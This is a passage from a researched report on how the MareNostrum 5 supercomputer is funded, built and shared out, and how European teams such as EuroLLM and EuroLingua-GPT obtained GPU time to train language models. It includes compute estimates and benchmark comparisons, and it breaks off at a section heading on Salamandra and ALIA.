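# MareNostrum 5 as a training platform for European language models

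## What is MareNostrum 5, and who controls its computing time?

MareNostrum 5, one of the largest supercomputers in Europe, is hosted and operated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments, paid for half of it, and a group of countries led by Spain paid for the other half. EuroHPC JU's purchase announcement, *MareNostrum5* (2022), lists medical research first among the intended uses, followed by artificial intelligence, climate research and engineering. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since become a large part of the AI work. Since 2024 EuroHPC JU has awarded large blocks of time to outside teams that build them, including EuroLLM and EuroLingua-GPT, and BSC has trained its own models on the same machine.

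BSC dates from 2005 and is a public consortium. The Spanish government holds 60% of it, the Catalan government 30% and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya 10%, according to Pineda's *Access to MareNostrum5 and other European HPC infrastructures*. EuroHPC JU is a separate legal entity based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, the participating countries and some private associations. Its Governing Board takes the main decisions.

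### Dates, cost and funders

EuroHPC JU signed the purchase contract in June 2022 with Bull SAS, a subsidiary of the French company Atos. *Inauguração supercomputador MareNostrum 5*, an announcement from FCCN, Portugal's scientific computing agency, dates the inauguration to 21 December 2023. Researchers had to wait until 29 April 2024, when a month of pre-production began for projects that already had computing time, according to *MareNostrum 5* by BSC's operations director, Girona (2024). About 180 projects and more than 1,600 people had access at that point.

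Published costs range from EUR 151 million to EUR 223 million, mostly because they cover different things. The lowest, EUR 151.41 million, is the purchase budget. BSC put the total at EUR 202 million, including the purchase. Pineda and Girona (2023), in *Access to MareNostrum5 and other European HPC infrastructures*, also expected a cost of ownership above EUR 200 million over five years. The extra EUR 50 million or so is presumably the cost of running the machine. The highest figure comes from an early plan for purchase, installation and five years of operation, which the Spanish government published in La Moncloa's *MareNostrum 5 to include experimental platform for creating "Made in Europe" supercomputing*.

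EuroHPC JU lists Spain, Portugal and Türkiye as MareNostrum 5's partner countries. The funding notice on *MareNostrum 5*, a page from Portugal's national computing network (RNCA), also names Croatia, but the same page describes the consortium as Spain, Portugal and Türkiye only. Croatia may have belonged to an earlier version of the consortium. It appears to have no share of the computing time, since the other three countries' shares add up to the entire half reserved for national use.

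### The hardware

A supercomputer is a large number of separate computers, called nodes, on a very fast network. MareNostrum 5 has two main groups of them. The general-purpose partition has 6,480 nodes with ordinary processors and suits simulation programs written for such chips. The accelerated partition, or ACC partition, has 1,120 nodes with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Language-model training consists almost entirely of such multiplications, so the ACC partition is the part that matters here. It has about one node in seven and more than four-fifths of the machine's peak speed. (All this is the hardware of 2023, before the AI upgrade of about EUR 129 million in EuroHPC JU's *Contract signed to boost MareNostrum 5's AI capabilities* (2026).)

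*Introducing MareNostrum5* (Banchelli, Garcia-Gasulla et al., 2025) describes the ACC node, which holds two Intel processors, 512 GB of ordinary memory and four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU has 64 GB of its own fast memory, whereas H100s more commonly have 80 GB. Any two GPUs in a node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, at 300 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Data going to a GPU in another node travels over InfiniBand, the network that runs through the whole machine. Each GPU has its own InfiniBand link of 200 gigabits per second in each direction, or 50 gigabytes per second counting both. Bandwidth between two GPUs in the same node is therefore about six times higher than between GPUs in different nodes.

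*MareNostrum 5 System and Support* (Vicente, 2025), by BSC's user support manager, describes an InfiniBand network divided into seven "islands" of 160 nodes, or 640 GPUs, each. All the nodes in an island can communicate at full speed at the same time. Capacity between islands is half that, so a job that spreads over several islands can run into congestion.

Sources give two very different speeds for this partition. It reached 175.3 petaflops, or 175.3 quadrillion operations per second, in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. That test uses 64-bit numbers, the precision that scientific simulation needs. Language-model training needs only 16-bit numbers, which the H100 processes in special circuits called tensor cores. Vicente puts their peak at about one petaflop per GPU, which gives the whole partition a theoretical peak of 4.48 exaflops, some 25 times the TOP500 result. No real program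 comes close to that peak. TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC* ranks the partition 8th in November 2023 and 14th in November 2025, after newer machines had passed it.

### How the owners divide the time

Supercomputing centres count time in node hours or GPU hours: one node, or one GPU, in use for one hour. On the ACC partition a node hour equals four GPU hours, and a reader who mixes up the two units will be wrong by a factor of four. With 1,120 nodes of four GPUs, the partition has 4,480 GPUs. A year has 8,760 hours. The theoretical capacity is therefore

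4,480 × 8,760 ≈ 39.2 million GPU hours a year,

or 9.8 million node hours. Maintenance, breakdowns and gaps between jobs all reduce it.

The owners split this capacity in proportion to what they paid. When EuroHPC JU announced the purchase of MareNostrum 5, it said that it had provided half of the investment, so half of the computing resources go to users who apply through its calls. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives 50% as the maximum for its share of any "pre-exascale" machine, the class just below a billion billion operations per second.

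Regulation 2021/1173, which governs EuroHPC JU and is available on EUR-Lex, also makes the EU's share of time proportional to its contribution, with a limit of 50% for exascale machines and 35% for the class below. MareNostrum 5 does not reach exascale, but the 35% limit may not apply to it either. Its funding came partly from Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, and it appears to belong to a first generation of machines that EuroHPC JU planned under an earlier regulation of 2018. The best evidence for the EU's half share is therefore what EuroHPC JU has published about MareNostrum 5 itself.

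The regulation leaves the countries to agree on how to divide the national half. *MareNostrum5 Pilot Erişim Başvuruları* (Sarıkurt Malcıoğlu, 2025), a presentation from Türkiye's research council TÜBİTAK, lists their shares of the whole machine as 35.13% for Spain, 9.87% for Türkiye and 5% for Portugal. Türkiye's share comes to 110 of the 1,120 nodes. The table below includes the other owners' shares in nodes, calculated the same way.

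| Owner | Share of time | Equivalent in ACC nodes | GPU hours a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC JU | 50% | 560 | 19.6 million |
| Spain | 35.13% | 393 | 13.8 million |
| Türkiye | 9.87% | 110 | 3.9 million |
| Portugal | 5% | 56 | 2.0 million |

Each owner decides how its share of the computing time is used. For the EU's half, the Governing Board decides who may use the machine and on what terms, and EuroHPC JU awards the time, mostly through competitive access calls. The board can also set separate rules for projects considered strategic for the EU. Outside these calls, the executive director grants direct access when the EU requests it for an emergency or for its security and defence. BSC runs jobs for users of the EU's half but does not select those users, and every January it must send the board an audit report on how much time they used.

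### Where BSC gets time for its own models

BSC operates the machine but has no reserved share of EuroHPC's half of the computing time. Its researchers can apply for that time as other Europeans do, but the time BSC itself controls comes from Spain's 35%.

Most of the Spanish portion goes to the Spanish Supercomputing Network (RES), which runs a national competition for researchers. *MareNostrum 5*, published by RES, puts the network's share at 80% of the Spanish capacity. BSC's 2019–2020 table for the previous MareNostrum also gave the network 80%, with 15% for BSC's own research, allocated by an internal process, and 5% at the disposal of its director. BSC probably still has the remaining 20% on the new machine, though the published figures confirm only the network's 80%. If so, BSC has about 7% of MareNostrum 5 to itself, or at most 2.8 million GPU hours a year on the ACC partition.

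Although 2.8 million GPU-hours is a lot of time for a research institute, it is rather little for training a large language model. In October 2024, Girona reported that BSC had tested training a 40-billion-parameter model on 512 nodes. A job of that size occupies 2,048 GPUs and would use up those hours in eight weeks.

BSC can get more time through the network's 80%, whose allocation its owners can influence. Under the access rules of the Spanish Supercomputing Network (2025), a four-person committee with only one member from BSC ranks ordinary applications for computing projects on scientific merit and need. However, one of the administrations behind BSC can ask for a project to count as "strategic". BSC's Executive Committee decides on the request, and the project still goes through a quality review. Separately, innovative projects that want more than 5% of a partition need the approval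 of BSC's Governing Council, which can grant it only once a year and without renewal. A national programme to build language models in Spanish and Catalan would fit the description of a strategic project well. The Spanish and Catalan governments, which together hold 90% of BSC, can in this way steer a good part of Spain's time towards work they care about, including BSC's own.

### How much computation a language model needs

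Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a very large body of text. What it learns is stored in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A mid-sized model has several billion of them.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the GPUs split a batch of text, and each GPU calculates how the parameters should change to improve the predictions on its portion. The GPUs then combine their results over the network and update the parameters before starting the next batch. EuroLLM-1.7B, for example, is a small model that its developers trained on MareNostrum 5. Vicente reports that its training used 256 GPUs and batches of 3,072 sequences, about 12 million tokens, so each GPU handled 12 sequences per step. At that batch size, a trillion tokens take about 80,000 consecutive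 steps.

This is why a training run cannot be split into small independent jobs that run whenever GPUs are free, as many other projects can. All the GPUs have to be available together, and the slowest one limits the speed of the rest. Memory is a second reason to use many GPUs. With the most common training method, a model takes up around 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 160 GB before it processes any text, and each of these GPUs has only 64 GB.

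A simple formula gives the total amount of work:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, notably those that grow with the length of the text the model reads at once, but it is good enough for planning.

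For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 40% of its theoretical peak, the job takes 150 million GPU seconds, or about 42,000 GPU hours. One GPU would need almost five years, and 256 GPUs would need a week if nothing went wrong. The job would use about a thousandth of the GPU hours that the ACC partition can supply in a year.

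The weak point of this estimate is the assumed speed of 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, which BSC's own planning suggests was optimistic for MareNostrum 5 in its first year. Girona expected a model with 7 billion parameters to process 7 trillion tokens in one month on 128 nodes. By the formula, that run requires 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 220 trillion per second on each of the 512 GPUs, a little over half the assumed rate. At that speed, the 10-billion-parameter example would take about 75,000 GPU hours instead of 42,000. BSC's month-long run would also have occupied 128 nodes continuously, which is more than the entire share of either Türkiye or Portugal and about a third of Spain's.

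## How do outside teams get time, and how much is available?

Outside teams get time on EuroHPC's half of MareNostrum 5 mainly by applying to competitive access calls. Some close twice a year, others close every month or two, and a few take applications at any time. The older calls are for science in general. EuroHPC JU opened a faster one for AI in 2024, and in 2025 it introduced separate AI routes for companies and for researchers.

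The table lists the routes roughly in the order they opened. Most of the terms come from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*, and *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national centre.

| Route | Open to | Selection | Deadlines and wait | Length | Size of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Teams testing their code | First come, first served | Monthly; 2–3 weeks | Up to 3 months | Small, fixed |
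| Development | Teams writing or improving code | First come, first served | Monthly; 2–3 weeks | 6 or 12 months | Small, fixed |
| Regular | Science and industry | Peer review | Twice a year; 4 months | 12 months | Large, varies |
| Extreme Scale | Science, industry, public sector | Peer review | Twice a year; 6 months | 12 months | Up to millions of GPU hours |
| AI and Data-Intensive Applications (2024–2025) | Companies, public bodies, researchers | Peer review, then first come, first served | Every two months; 1 month | 12 months | 128,000 GPU hours on the ACC partition |
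| AI Factory: Playground | Start-ups and small firms new to supercomputers | First come, first served | No deadlines; very short wait | Short | Small |
| AI Factory: Fast Lane | Start-ups and small firms with some experience | First come, first served | No deadlines; short wait | Up to 3 months | Up to 50,000 GPU hours |
| AI Factory: Large Scale | Start-ups and small firms with mature projects | Expert panel | Set deadlines | 3, 6 or 12 months | Over 50,000 GPU hours |
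| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, firms in EU-funded projects | Peer review, then first come, first served | Every two months; 1 month | 6 months | Fixed |
| Strategic | Projects judged to serve EU goals | Governing Board | No open call | Varies | Over 10 million GPU hours for OpenEuroLLM, on four machines |

### Test runs and the large scientific calls

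A team that wants a long training run must first show that its software uses many GPUs efficiently, and it can gather this evidence through Benchmark access. The team might run its training code briefly on 4, 16 and 64 nodes, measure how many tokens each GPU processes per second, and include the results in its application for a Regular or Extreme Scale award. In the Benchmark call, EuroHPC JU (2025) grants requests in order of arrival until the month's quota runs out, except that an applicant's second request in the same month waits behind other applicants' first requests. Development access follows the same queueing rule but lasts longer, because improving code takes more time than measuring its performance.

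Regular and Extreme Scale access are the established routes to large amounts of computing time. Extreme Scale applicants have to justify their need for a very large allocation and their ability to use it, according to *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*, a notice from the operators of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. The call covers MareNostrum 5, LUMI, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany.

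This route is slow. IT4Innovations lists the 2026 deadlines as 4 May and 19 October, though the LUMI notice gives a date one week earlier for the first. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the Governing Board's approval of the eighth Extreme Scale selection under 17 November 2026. If that was the spring round, as the dates suggest, applicants waited more than six months for a decision. A team that missed the October deadline would probably not start training before late 2027.

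### The AI call of 2024

The AI and Data-Intensive Applications call had its first deadline on 15 April 2024, two weeks before MareNostrum 5's pre-production month began. Access through this call was much quicker. In its 2024 rules, EuroHPC JU promised access within a month of each deadline, but under the timetable in those rules, mid-April applicants would get a decision in mid-May and start in June.

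Any company, public body or research organisation in the EU or an associated country could apply, as long as the project's leader had an employment contract there running at least three months beyond the award. BSC first checked whether the project was technically feasible on its machine, and a rejection at this stage ended the application. BSC had no say in the scientific ranking. Two independent experts then scored the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total.

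Once proposals passed that threshold, EuroHPC JU gave them time in the order they arrived, regardless of score, until the time available for that deadline ran out. An adequate application could therefore get time ahead of an excellent one that arrived later. This allows fast decisions, but it is a weak way to choose the best language-model projects when computing time is scarce.

The rules made only 129,377 node hours available on the ACC partition, in fixed awards of 32,000, which is enough for four projects. Leonardo offered more than four times as many node hours, and LUMI nearly three times as many. It is unclear whether the MareNostrum 5 figure applied to all of 2024 or to each of the year's five deadlines. The total was under 3% of what EuroHPC's half of the partition can supply annually if the figure covered the whole year, or about 13% if it applied to each deadline.

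An award of 32,000 node hours equals 128,000 GPU hours, which lasts three weeks on 64 nodes (256 GPUs). At the speed implied by BSC's early planning, that would be enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. So a careful team could pretrain a mid-sized model on one award, with little left over for failed runs or experiments. An Extreme Scale award of 5 million GPU hours would be 39 times as large and would use a quarter of EuroHPC's annual time on the partition.

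Teams awarded time had to file a final report within three months of finishing or risk disqualification from later calls. They agreed that EuroHPC JU could publish the report a year after the allocation ended. They also had to acknowledge EuroHPC JU in publications and promise not to use the results for military purposes. The rules did not require teams to release their models or training data, so whether they did depended on the teams and their other funders.

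### AI Factories and the turn towards start-ups

While this call was running, the EU amended EuroHPC JU's legal mandate through Regulation 2024/1732, giving it the new task of developing and operating AI Factories. These are centres built around a supercomputer that offer AI developers computing time, training and technical help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced in 2023 that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The Commission proposed the amendment in January 2024 and the Council adopted it on 17 June, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024).

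Start-ups could already apply to the AI call two months before the Council voted on the amendment, which added money and priority. The amendment allowed EuroHPC JU to spend up to EUR 800 million of EU funds by 2027 on new or upgraded AI supercomputers, plus up to EUR 15 million on each AI factory's services. The Commission approved BSC's factory as one of the first seven in December 2024, and the factory began work in April 2025.

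The access policy that followed reflects this priority, allowing up to 30% of EuroHPC's time to go to industrial AI projects and up to 25% to AI for science. Neither group is guaranteed any amount. If applied to the ACC partition alone, the limits would be 5.9 million and 4.9 million GPU hours a year. At least 45% would remain for everything else, from climate simulations to Extreme Scale language models.

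BSC AI Factory offers all three industrial access modes free to start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises. Companies that have won certain awards from the EIC Accelerator, the EU's funding scheme for start-ups, skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

Of the three modes, only Large Scale offers enough time to pretrain a sizeable model. Playground is for newcomers and short trials. Fast Lane's limit of 50,000 GPU hours is enough to run 256 GPUs for eight days. That might just be enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, but only at the faster of the two speeds estimated earlier. Most Fast Lane users will probably adapt an existing model to their own data, which takes far less computation. BSC AI Factory suggests Fast Lane for pilot deployments, applied research and early versions of products.

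BSC has also set up a EUR 2.3 million programme for Spanish firms, which gives 100 companies access to MareNostrum 5 and 14 weeks of mentoring (Catalan News, *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches AI accelerator for 100 startups*, 2026). Applications closed on 9 November 2026. Fourteen weeks shared among 100 companies suits product development much better than pretraining.

### What researchers can apply for now

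EuroHPC JU (2025) lists 11 April 2025 as the last regular deadline for the old AI call. On the same day, EuroHPC JU published the call for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. By June, its overview of access modes no longer included the old call. The new call appears to have taken over the old one's academic applicants, while companies outside EU-funded research projects now apply through the AI Factory modes.

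This is the natural entry point for a university group that wants to build a language model. In its call text, EuroHPC JU (2025) lists large language models among the work it wants to support. The criteria are the same as in 2024, and access should still start within a month of the deadline, but the award now lasts six months instead of twelve. That is enough for a group with its data and code ready, since 128,000 GPU hours take about three weeks on 256 GPUs. A group that still has to collect and clean its text could lose much of the period before training begins.

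Applications from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation and have priority. Academic teams without an EU grant compete for the remaining time. EuroHPC JU also warns that some partitions may be unavailable because of high demand, and advises applicants to choose another machine in that case. A language-model team that moves to LUMI, for example, has to test and often partly rewrite software tuned for MareNostrum 5's Nvidia chips before it runs well on LUMI's AMD GPUs.

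Teams in the three owner countries can also apply for national time. The Spanish Supercomputing Network accepts applications three times a year for projects that typically last four months. TÜBİTAK runs its own calls in Türkiye. Portugal's science foundation, FCT, runs open calls and offers InovIA, which gives small firms free time on MareNostrum 5 and on Deucalion, a smaller machine in Portugal.

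### Strategic access and the OpenEuroLLM award

The largest language-model award made public so far went to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for all the official EU languages. EuroHPC JU granted it strategic access in December 2025, outside the ordinary calls. OpenEuroLLM (2025) put the award at over 10 million GPU hours in total on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. That is about 78 times the size of a 2024 award. The consortium described itself as the first AI project to receive strategic access across several EuroHPC centres.

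The consortium did not publish how many of its 10 million GPU hours are on MareNostrum 5. An equal split between machines would give it 2.5 million there, about an eighth of EuroHPC's annual time on the ACC partition, but nothing indicates that the split was equal. The amount of computation in a GPU hour also varies by machine. Leonardo's A100 chips, for instance, are a generation older than the H100s in Barcelona. The total number of hours is therefore a poor guide to how large a model the consortium can train.

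OpenEuroLLM plans to use much of the time to train smaller models and compare their designs, so that it can apply the results to its large flagship models. This work fits badly into ordinary calls because a team cannot say in advance how many experiments it will need or which will produce useful results.

Destination Earth, the EU's project to build digital models of the planet, had used strategic access on LUMI and MareNostrum 5 before OpenEuroLLM, according to Vicente. EuroHPC JU published the decision to renew that access in October 2026. The Governing Board endorsed the executive director's assessment and selected Destination Earth for time in 2027 and 2028. A project with this status can plan two years ahead, whereas an Extreme Scale winner has one year. The selection is also more political, since a project has to match EU goals as well as have technical merit.

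### The AI upgrade of 2026

Teams on all of these routes have shared the same 1,120 nodes. ESA Phi-Lab Spain's *BSC AI Factory* lists the ACC partition as the one available to AI Factory users in the first half of 2026, so start-ups were using the same GPUs as scientists and the large language-model projects. The upgrade is meant to add capacity built for AI.

EuroHPC JU signed the contract on 26 January 2026 with Fsas Technologies, a Fujitsu subsidiary, and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *EuroHPC and the consortium led by Fsas Technologies and Telefónica* (2026) describes two new partitions, one for training language models and one for inference (running trained models). The equipment occupies two connected sites, BSC's main data centre and the nearby Torre Girona chapel.

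According to the Spanish Supercomputing Network, the training partition has 336 nodes with four Nvidia GB200 GPUs each (1,344 in all), and the inference partition has 144 nodes with four of the newer GB300s each (576 in all). Each training node has 744 GB of memory. This appears to be the GPUs' own memory, which would be 186 GB per GPU, almost three times as much as on the existing H100s. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 160 GB, so it would just fit on one of the new GPUs instead of needing at least three of the old ones.

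The network lists a peak of 28.8 exaflops for the training partition in 4-bit arithmetic. The ACC partition's peak of 4.48 exaflops is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise, so the two figures are not comparable. BSC AI Factory says the new hardware doubles the original capacity. That is about right at 16 bits, where the 1,920 new GPUs, at roughly 2.5 petaflops each, would reach a combined peak of about 4.8 exaflops.

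EuroHPC JU says the upgrade is primarily for start-ups and small firms, but also open to the wider research community. It will divide the time with the countries in proportion to what each side paid. EuroHPC paid half of the EUR 129 million, so it should get half of the new machine, or at most 5.9 million GPU hours a year on the training partition. Spain's contribution is EUR 60 million, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Public Service's *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026; "PaulNostrum" is a machine-translation error for MareNostrum). That leaves only about EUR 4.5 million for Portugal and Türkiye. If the countries also divide their half by investment, Spain will control about 47% of the new partitions, and Portugal and Türkiye will together control between 3% and 4%, down from almost 15% on the original machine.

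Spanish academics may gain less from the new partitions than Spain's share suggests. The Spanish Supercomputing Network lists its share of them as 20%, but doesn't make clear whether this is 20% of the machine or of Spain's part. Either way, it is less than the network's share of the ACC partition, which is 80% of Spain's part, or 28% of the whole. The smaller share fits an upgrade aimed mainly at companies.

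BSC planned to install the equipment in the first half of 2026. In late September, Noticia's *Глава Nvidia приедет в Барселону на открытие новых ИИ-мощностей MareNostrum 5* (2026) announced an opening event for 13 October with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and BSC's director, Mateo Valero. But on 22 October, Rojas (2026) still described the extension as "upcoming" in *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*, drawing on a blog post Nvidia published that week. The new partitions were probably not yet in general use in late October, whether or not the ceremony went ahead.

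## What has been trained with this time?

EuroLLM has produced the most language models of any outside project on MareNostrum 5, with three since 2024. EuroLingua-GPT received five times as many GPU hours but appears to have produced no model. BSC has trained three models of its own, the largest nearly twice the size of EuroLLM's largest.

### EuroLLM's partners and computing time

EuroLLM builds open language models for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, among them Catalan, Turkish and Ukrainian. Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) lists nine partners. Aveni, Naver Labs and Unbabel, a translation firm based in Lisbon, are companies. The other six are universities and research institutes in Portugal, France, Britain and the Netherlands. André Martins, a professor at Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico and Unbabel's chief scientist at the time, coordinates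 the project.

The project won 1.68 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 through Extreme Scale access, according to Martins's 2025 EuroHPC Summit talk, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*. This equals 420,000 node hours, or almost 9% of the annual capacity of EuroHPC's half of the ACC partition. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on the project's largest model, also acknowledges two grants from the AI and Data-Intensive Applications call. If both were standard awards on MareNostrum 5, they added 256,000 GPU hours. One may be the award for Tower, Unbabel's family of translation models, since Martins also led that project and its June 2024 start fits the call's first deadline.

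*EuroLLM* (Martins, Fernandes et al., 2024) introduced the project in September 2024, when the first model came out. The second followed on 9 December 2024. The consortium presented the third on 15 December 2025, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Técnico Launches EuroLLM-22B, Led by André Martins*. Each model saw about 4 trillion tokens in pretraining, so the compute required rises almost in proportion to model size. The consortium does not appear to have published GPU hours for each model, but the usual formula gives an estimate. The table shows estimates for two speeds, an optimistic 400 trillion operations per second per GPU and the 220 trillion implied by BSC's early planning.

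| Model | Parameters | Operations | GPU hours at 400 trillion per second | GPU hours at 220 trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.66 billion | 4.0 × 10²² | 28,000 | 50,000 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 9.15 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 153,000 | 277,000 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.64 billion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 377,000 | 686,000 |

Pretraining all three would therefore take between 560,000 and 1 million GPU hours, a third to three-fifths of the Extreme Scale award. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports using 400 GPUs for the middle model. At these speeds, that run would take 16 to 29 days without interruptions.

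A grant also has to cover work besides the main run. Before training, the team ran experiments to predict how model size and the mix of languages would affect results. After pretraining came instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to answer requests. EuroLLM-22B went through 10.6 million examples five times. Evaluation and failed runs also use GPU hours. The team may have done some of this work on other machines, so the gap between the award and the estimate does not measure waste.

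### How the team chose the training text

EuroLLM's training text was half English at first, because most of the good text on the web is in English. For the 9B model, code and mathematics made up another 5%, and the team divided the remaining 45% among the other 34 languages according to how much usable text it had found. After 3.6 trillion tokens, the team cut English to 32.5% and gave most of the difference to the other languages. In a short final phase of about 40 billion tokens, it raised the share of code and mathematics to 23%.

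The later phases also used better text. To find it, the team took English web pages already scored for educational value, translated them with Tower, and trained a small classifier, EuroFilter, on the translations. EuroFilter could then score pages in languages without such scores. For the 9B model, the team used the scores only in the last two phases. For the 22B model, it sorted all the non-English web text into three tiers and used the best tier last. It also extended the 22B model's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000.

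The consortium has released the models, the filtered web text, the instruction examples and its training code. This makes EuroLLM "fully open", whereas the developers of many well-known "open-weight" models release the parameters but little information about the data.

### How good is EuroLLM-22B?

In February 2026 the developers compared the instruction-tuned model with 12 models from outside the project, using tests in the 24 official EU languages. For the knowledge tests, three large language models each received the question, the tested model's answer and the correct answer, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. For translation, the developers used COMET-22, a model that scores a translation against the original text and a human reference translation.

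The table shows results on MMLU-ProX, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and WMT24++, a translation test.

| Model | Openness | MMLU-ProX | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Fully open | 46.8 | 83.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B | Fully open | 39.0 | 83.6 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | Fully open | 37.8 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B (US) | Fully open | 58.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B (France) | Open weights | 65.6 | 79.7 |
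| Gemma-3-27B (US) | Open weights | 61.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B (China) | Open weights | 71.3 | 81.8 |

EuroLLM-22B is among the best of these models at translation but far behind most of them on knowledge. Gemma-3-27B is the strongest alternative, since it is about the same size, translates equally well and scores 15 points higher on MMLU-ProX. Qwen leads by more than 24 points, and its lead might be larger with reasoning mode on, because the developers tested every model without reasoning. The main argument for EuroLLM is therefore its openness. The American OLMo is also open and does better on knowledge, but it is much worse at translating into and out of European languages.

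The win over Apertus-70B, a model three times as large, calls for some caution. Apertus-70B scored lower on WMT24++ than its 8-billion-parameter sibling, which got 81.5. This odd result may reflect trouble following the test's instructions more than weak language skills. *EuroLLM-22B* reports that Apertus-70B has an advantage before instruction tuning. Training Apertus-70B on 15 trillion tokens took, by the formula, nearly 12 times as much computation as training EuroLLM-22B.

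Instruction tuning made a large difference within the EuroLLM family too. An earlier version of EuroLLM-22B scored 39.3 on MMLU-ProX. The new version started from a similar pretrained model and scored 7.5 points higher, mostly because of better instruction examples. Going from 9B to 22B parameters brought almost the same gain, 7.8 points, but took about two and a half times the pretraining compute. It added only 0.3 points on WMT24++, so a team that mainly wants good translation could have stopped at 9B.

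A later test with human raters casts some doubt on the translation scores. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) asked one native speaker in each of seven languages to rate translations of ten English documents without knowing which system had produced them. Unbabel's Tower+ 72B came first in every language. EuroLLM-9B scored well below it, in a group with Qwen3-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, although it had scored higher than both model types on COMET-22. The test was small, with only 70 documents in all, and the raters concentrated on fluency, but it suggests that a lead of two to four COMET points may be hard for a reader to notice.

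### EuroLingua-GPT

EuroLingua-GPT had far more computing time. Its partners were Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* lists an award of 2.2 million node hours on the ACC partition from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2025. That equals 8.8 million GPU hours, or 22% of the partition's theoretical annual capacity and 45% of EuroHPC's half of that capacity. Using it all would have required about 1,000 GPUs running day and night for twelve months.

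*AI Sweden and Fraunhofer to develop European Language Models*, from Sweden's supercomputing competence centre ENCCS, puts the award much lower, at 430,000 node hours, or 1.72 million GPU hours. The larger figure of 8.8 million GPU hours is almost certainly right, because both Fraunhofer IAIS's *Breakthrough for generative AI research in Germany and Europe* and AI Sweden's *EuroLingua-GPT* give it. The smaller figure is close to EuroLLM's 420,000 node hours, so ENCCS may have mixed up the two projects.

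The partners planned a family of open models with 7 billion to 180 billion parameters, covering about 45 languages and language varieties. They also wanted to study how data quality and the number of languages affect a model. In theory, the GPU time was sufficient. Pretraining a 180-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens would take 3 million GPU hours at the optimistic speed and 5.5 million at the slower one, leaving at least 3 million for smaller models and experiments.

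In May 2024 Fraunhofer IAIS expected to publish the first joint models within months. AI Sweden's project page still lists the models only as expected outcomes, and none appears to have come out under the EuroLingua name. A Fraunhofer-led consortium trained Teuken-7B, a multilingual model that could be mistaken for a product of this award, on the JUWELS supercomputer in Jülich, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*. In *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks*, the institute described MareNostrum 5 as a place to continue that training later.

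Some research did come out of it, probably including a better method for filtering training text. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) acknowledges EuroHPC and BSC for time on MareNostrum 5. It does not name EuroLingua-GPT, but its subject matches the first item in the project plan, and TrustLLM, an EU project that includes both partners, partly funded it. The researchers had large language models rate the educational value of documents, then trained small, efficient models to imitate those ratings across 35 languages. They kept a document only if three of these models all ranked it highly enough.

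To test the method, the researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on the filtered text in 13 languages. The stricter of two filters kept 15.8% fewer tokens than FineWeb2, a large public collection filtered by simple rules, and raised final test scores by 7.2%. The looser one kept 4.8% more tokens and still raised scores by 4.6%. The result is useful for training European models, but runs of this size would use only a small part of 8.8 million GPU hours.

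The project also promised training software, which now exists. In *Modalities, a PyTorch-native Framework For Large-scale LLM Training and Research*, Lübbering, Ruland and colleagues (2026) present an open-source package that lets researchers swap parts of a training set-up without rewriting its code. They showed that it works on up to 1,024 GPUs, though the test ran on Leonardo in Italy.

There is no public record of how much of the award the partners used. They may have trained large models and chosen not to release them, or left much of the time unused. They seem unlikely to have trained a 180-billion-parameter model suitable for further work, since a new Fraunhofer project on MareNostrum 5 starts from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models and Soofi, another European family.

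### Salamandra and ALIA

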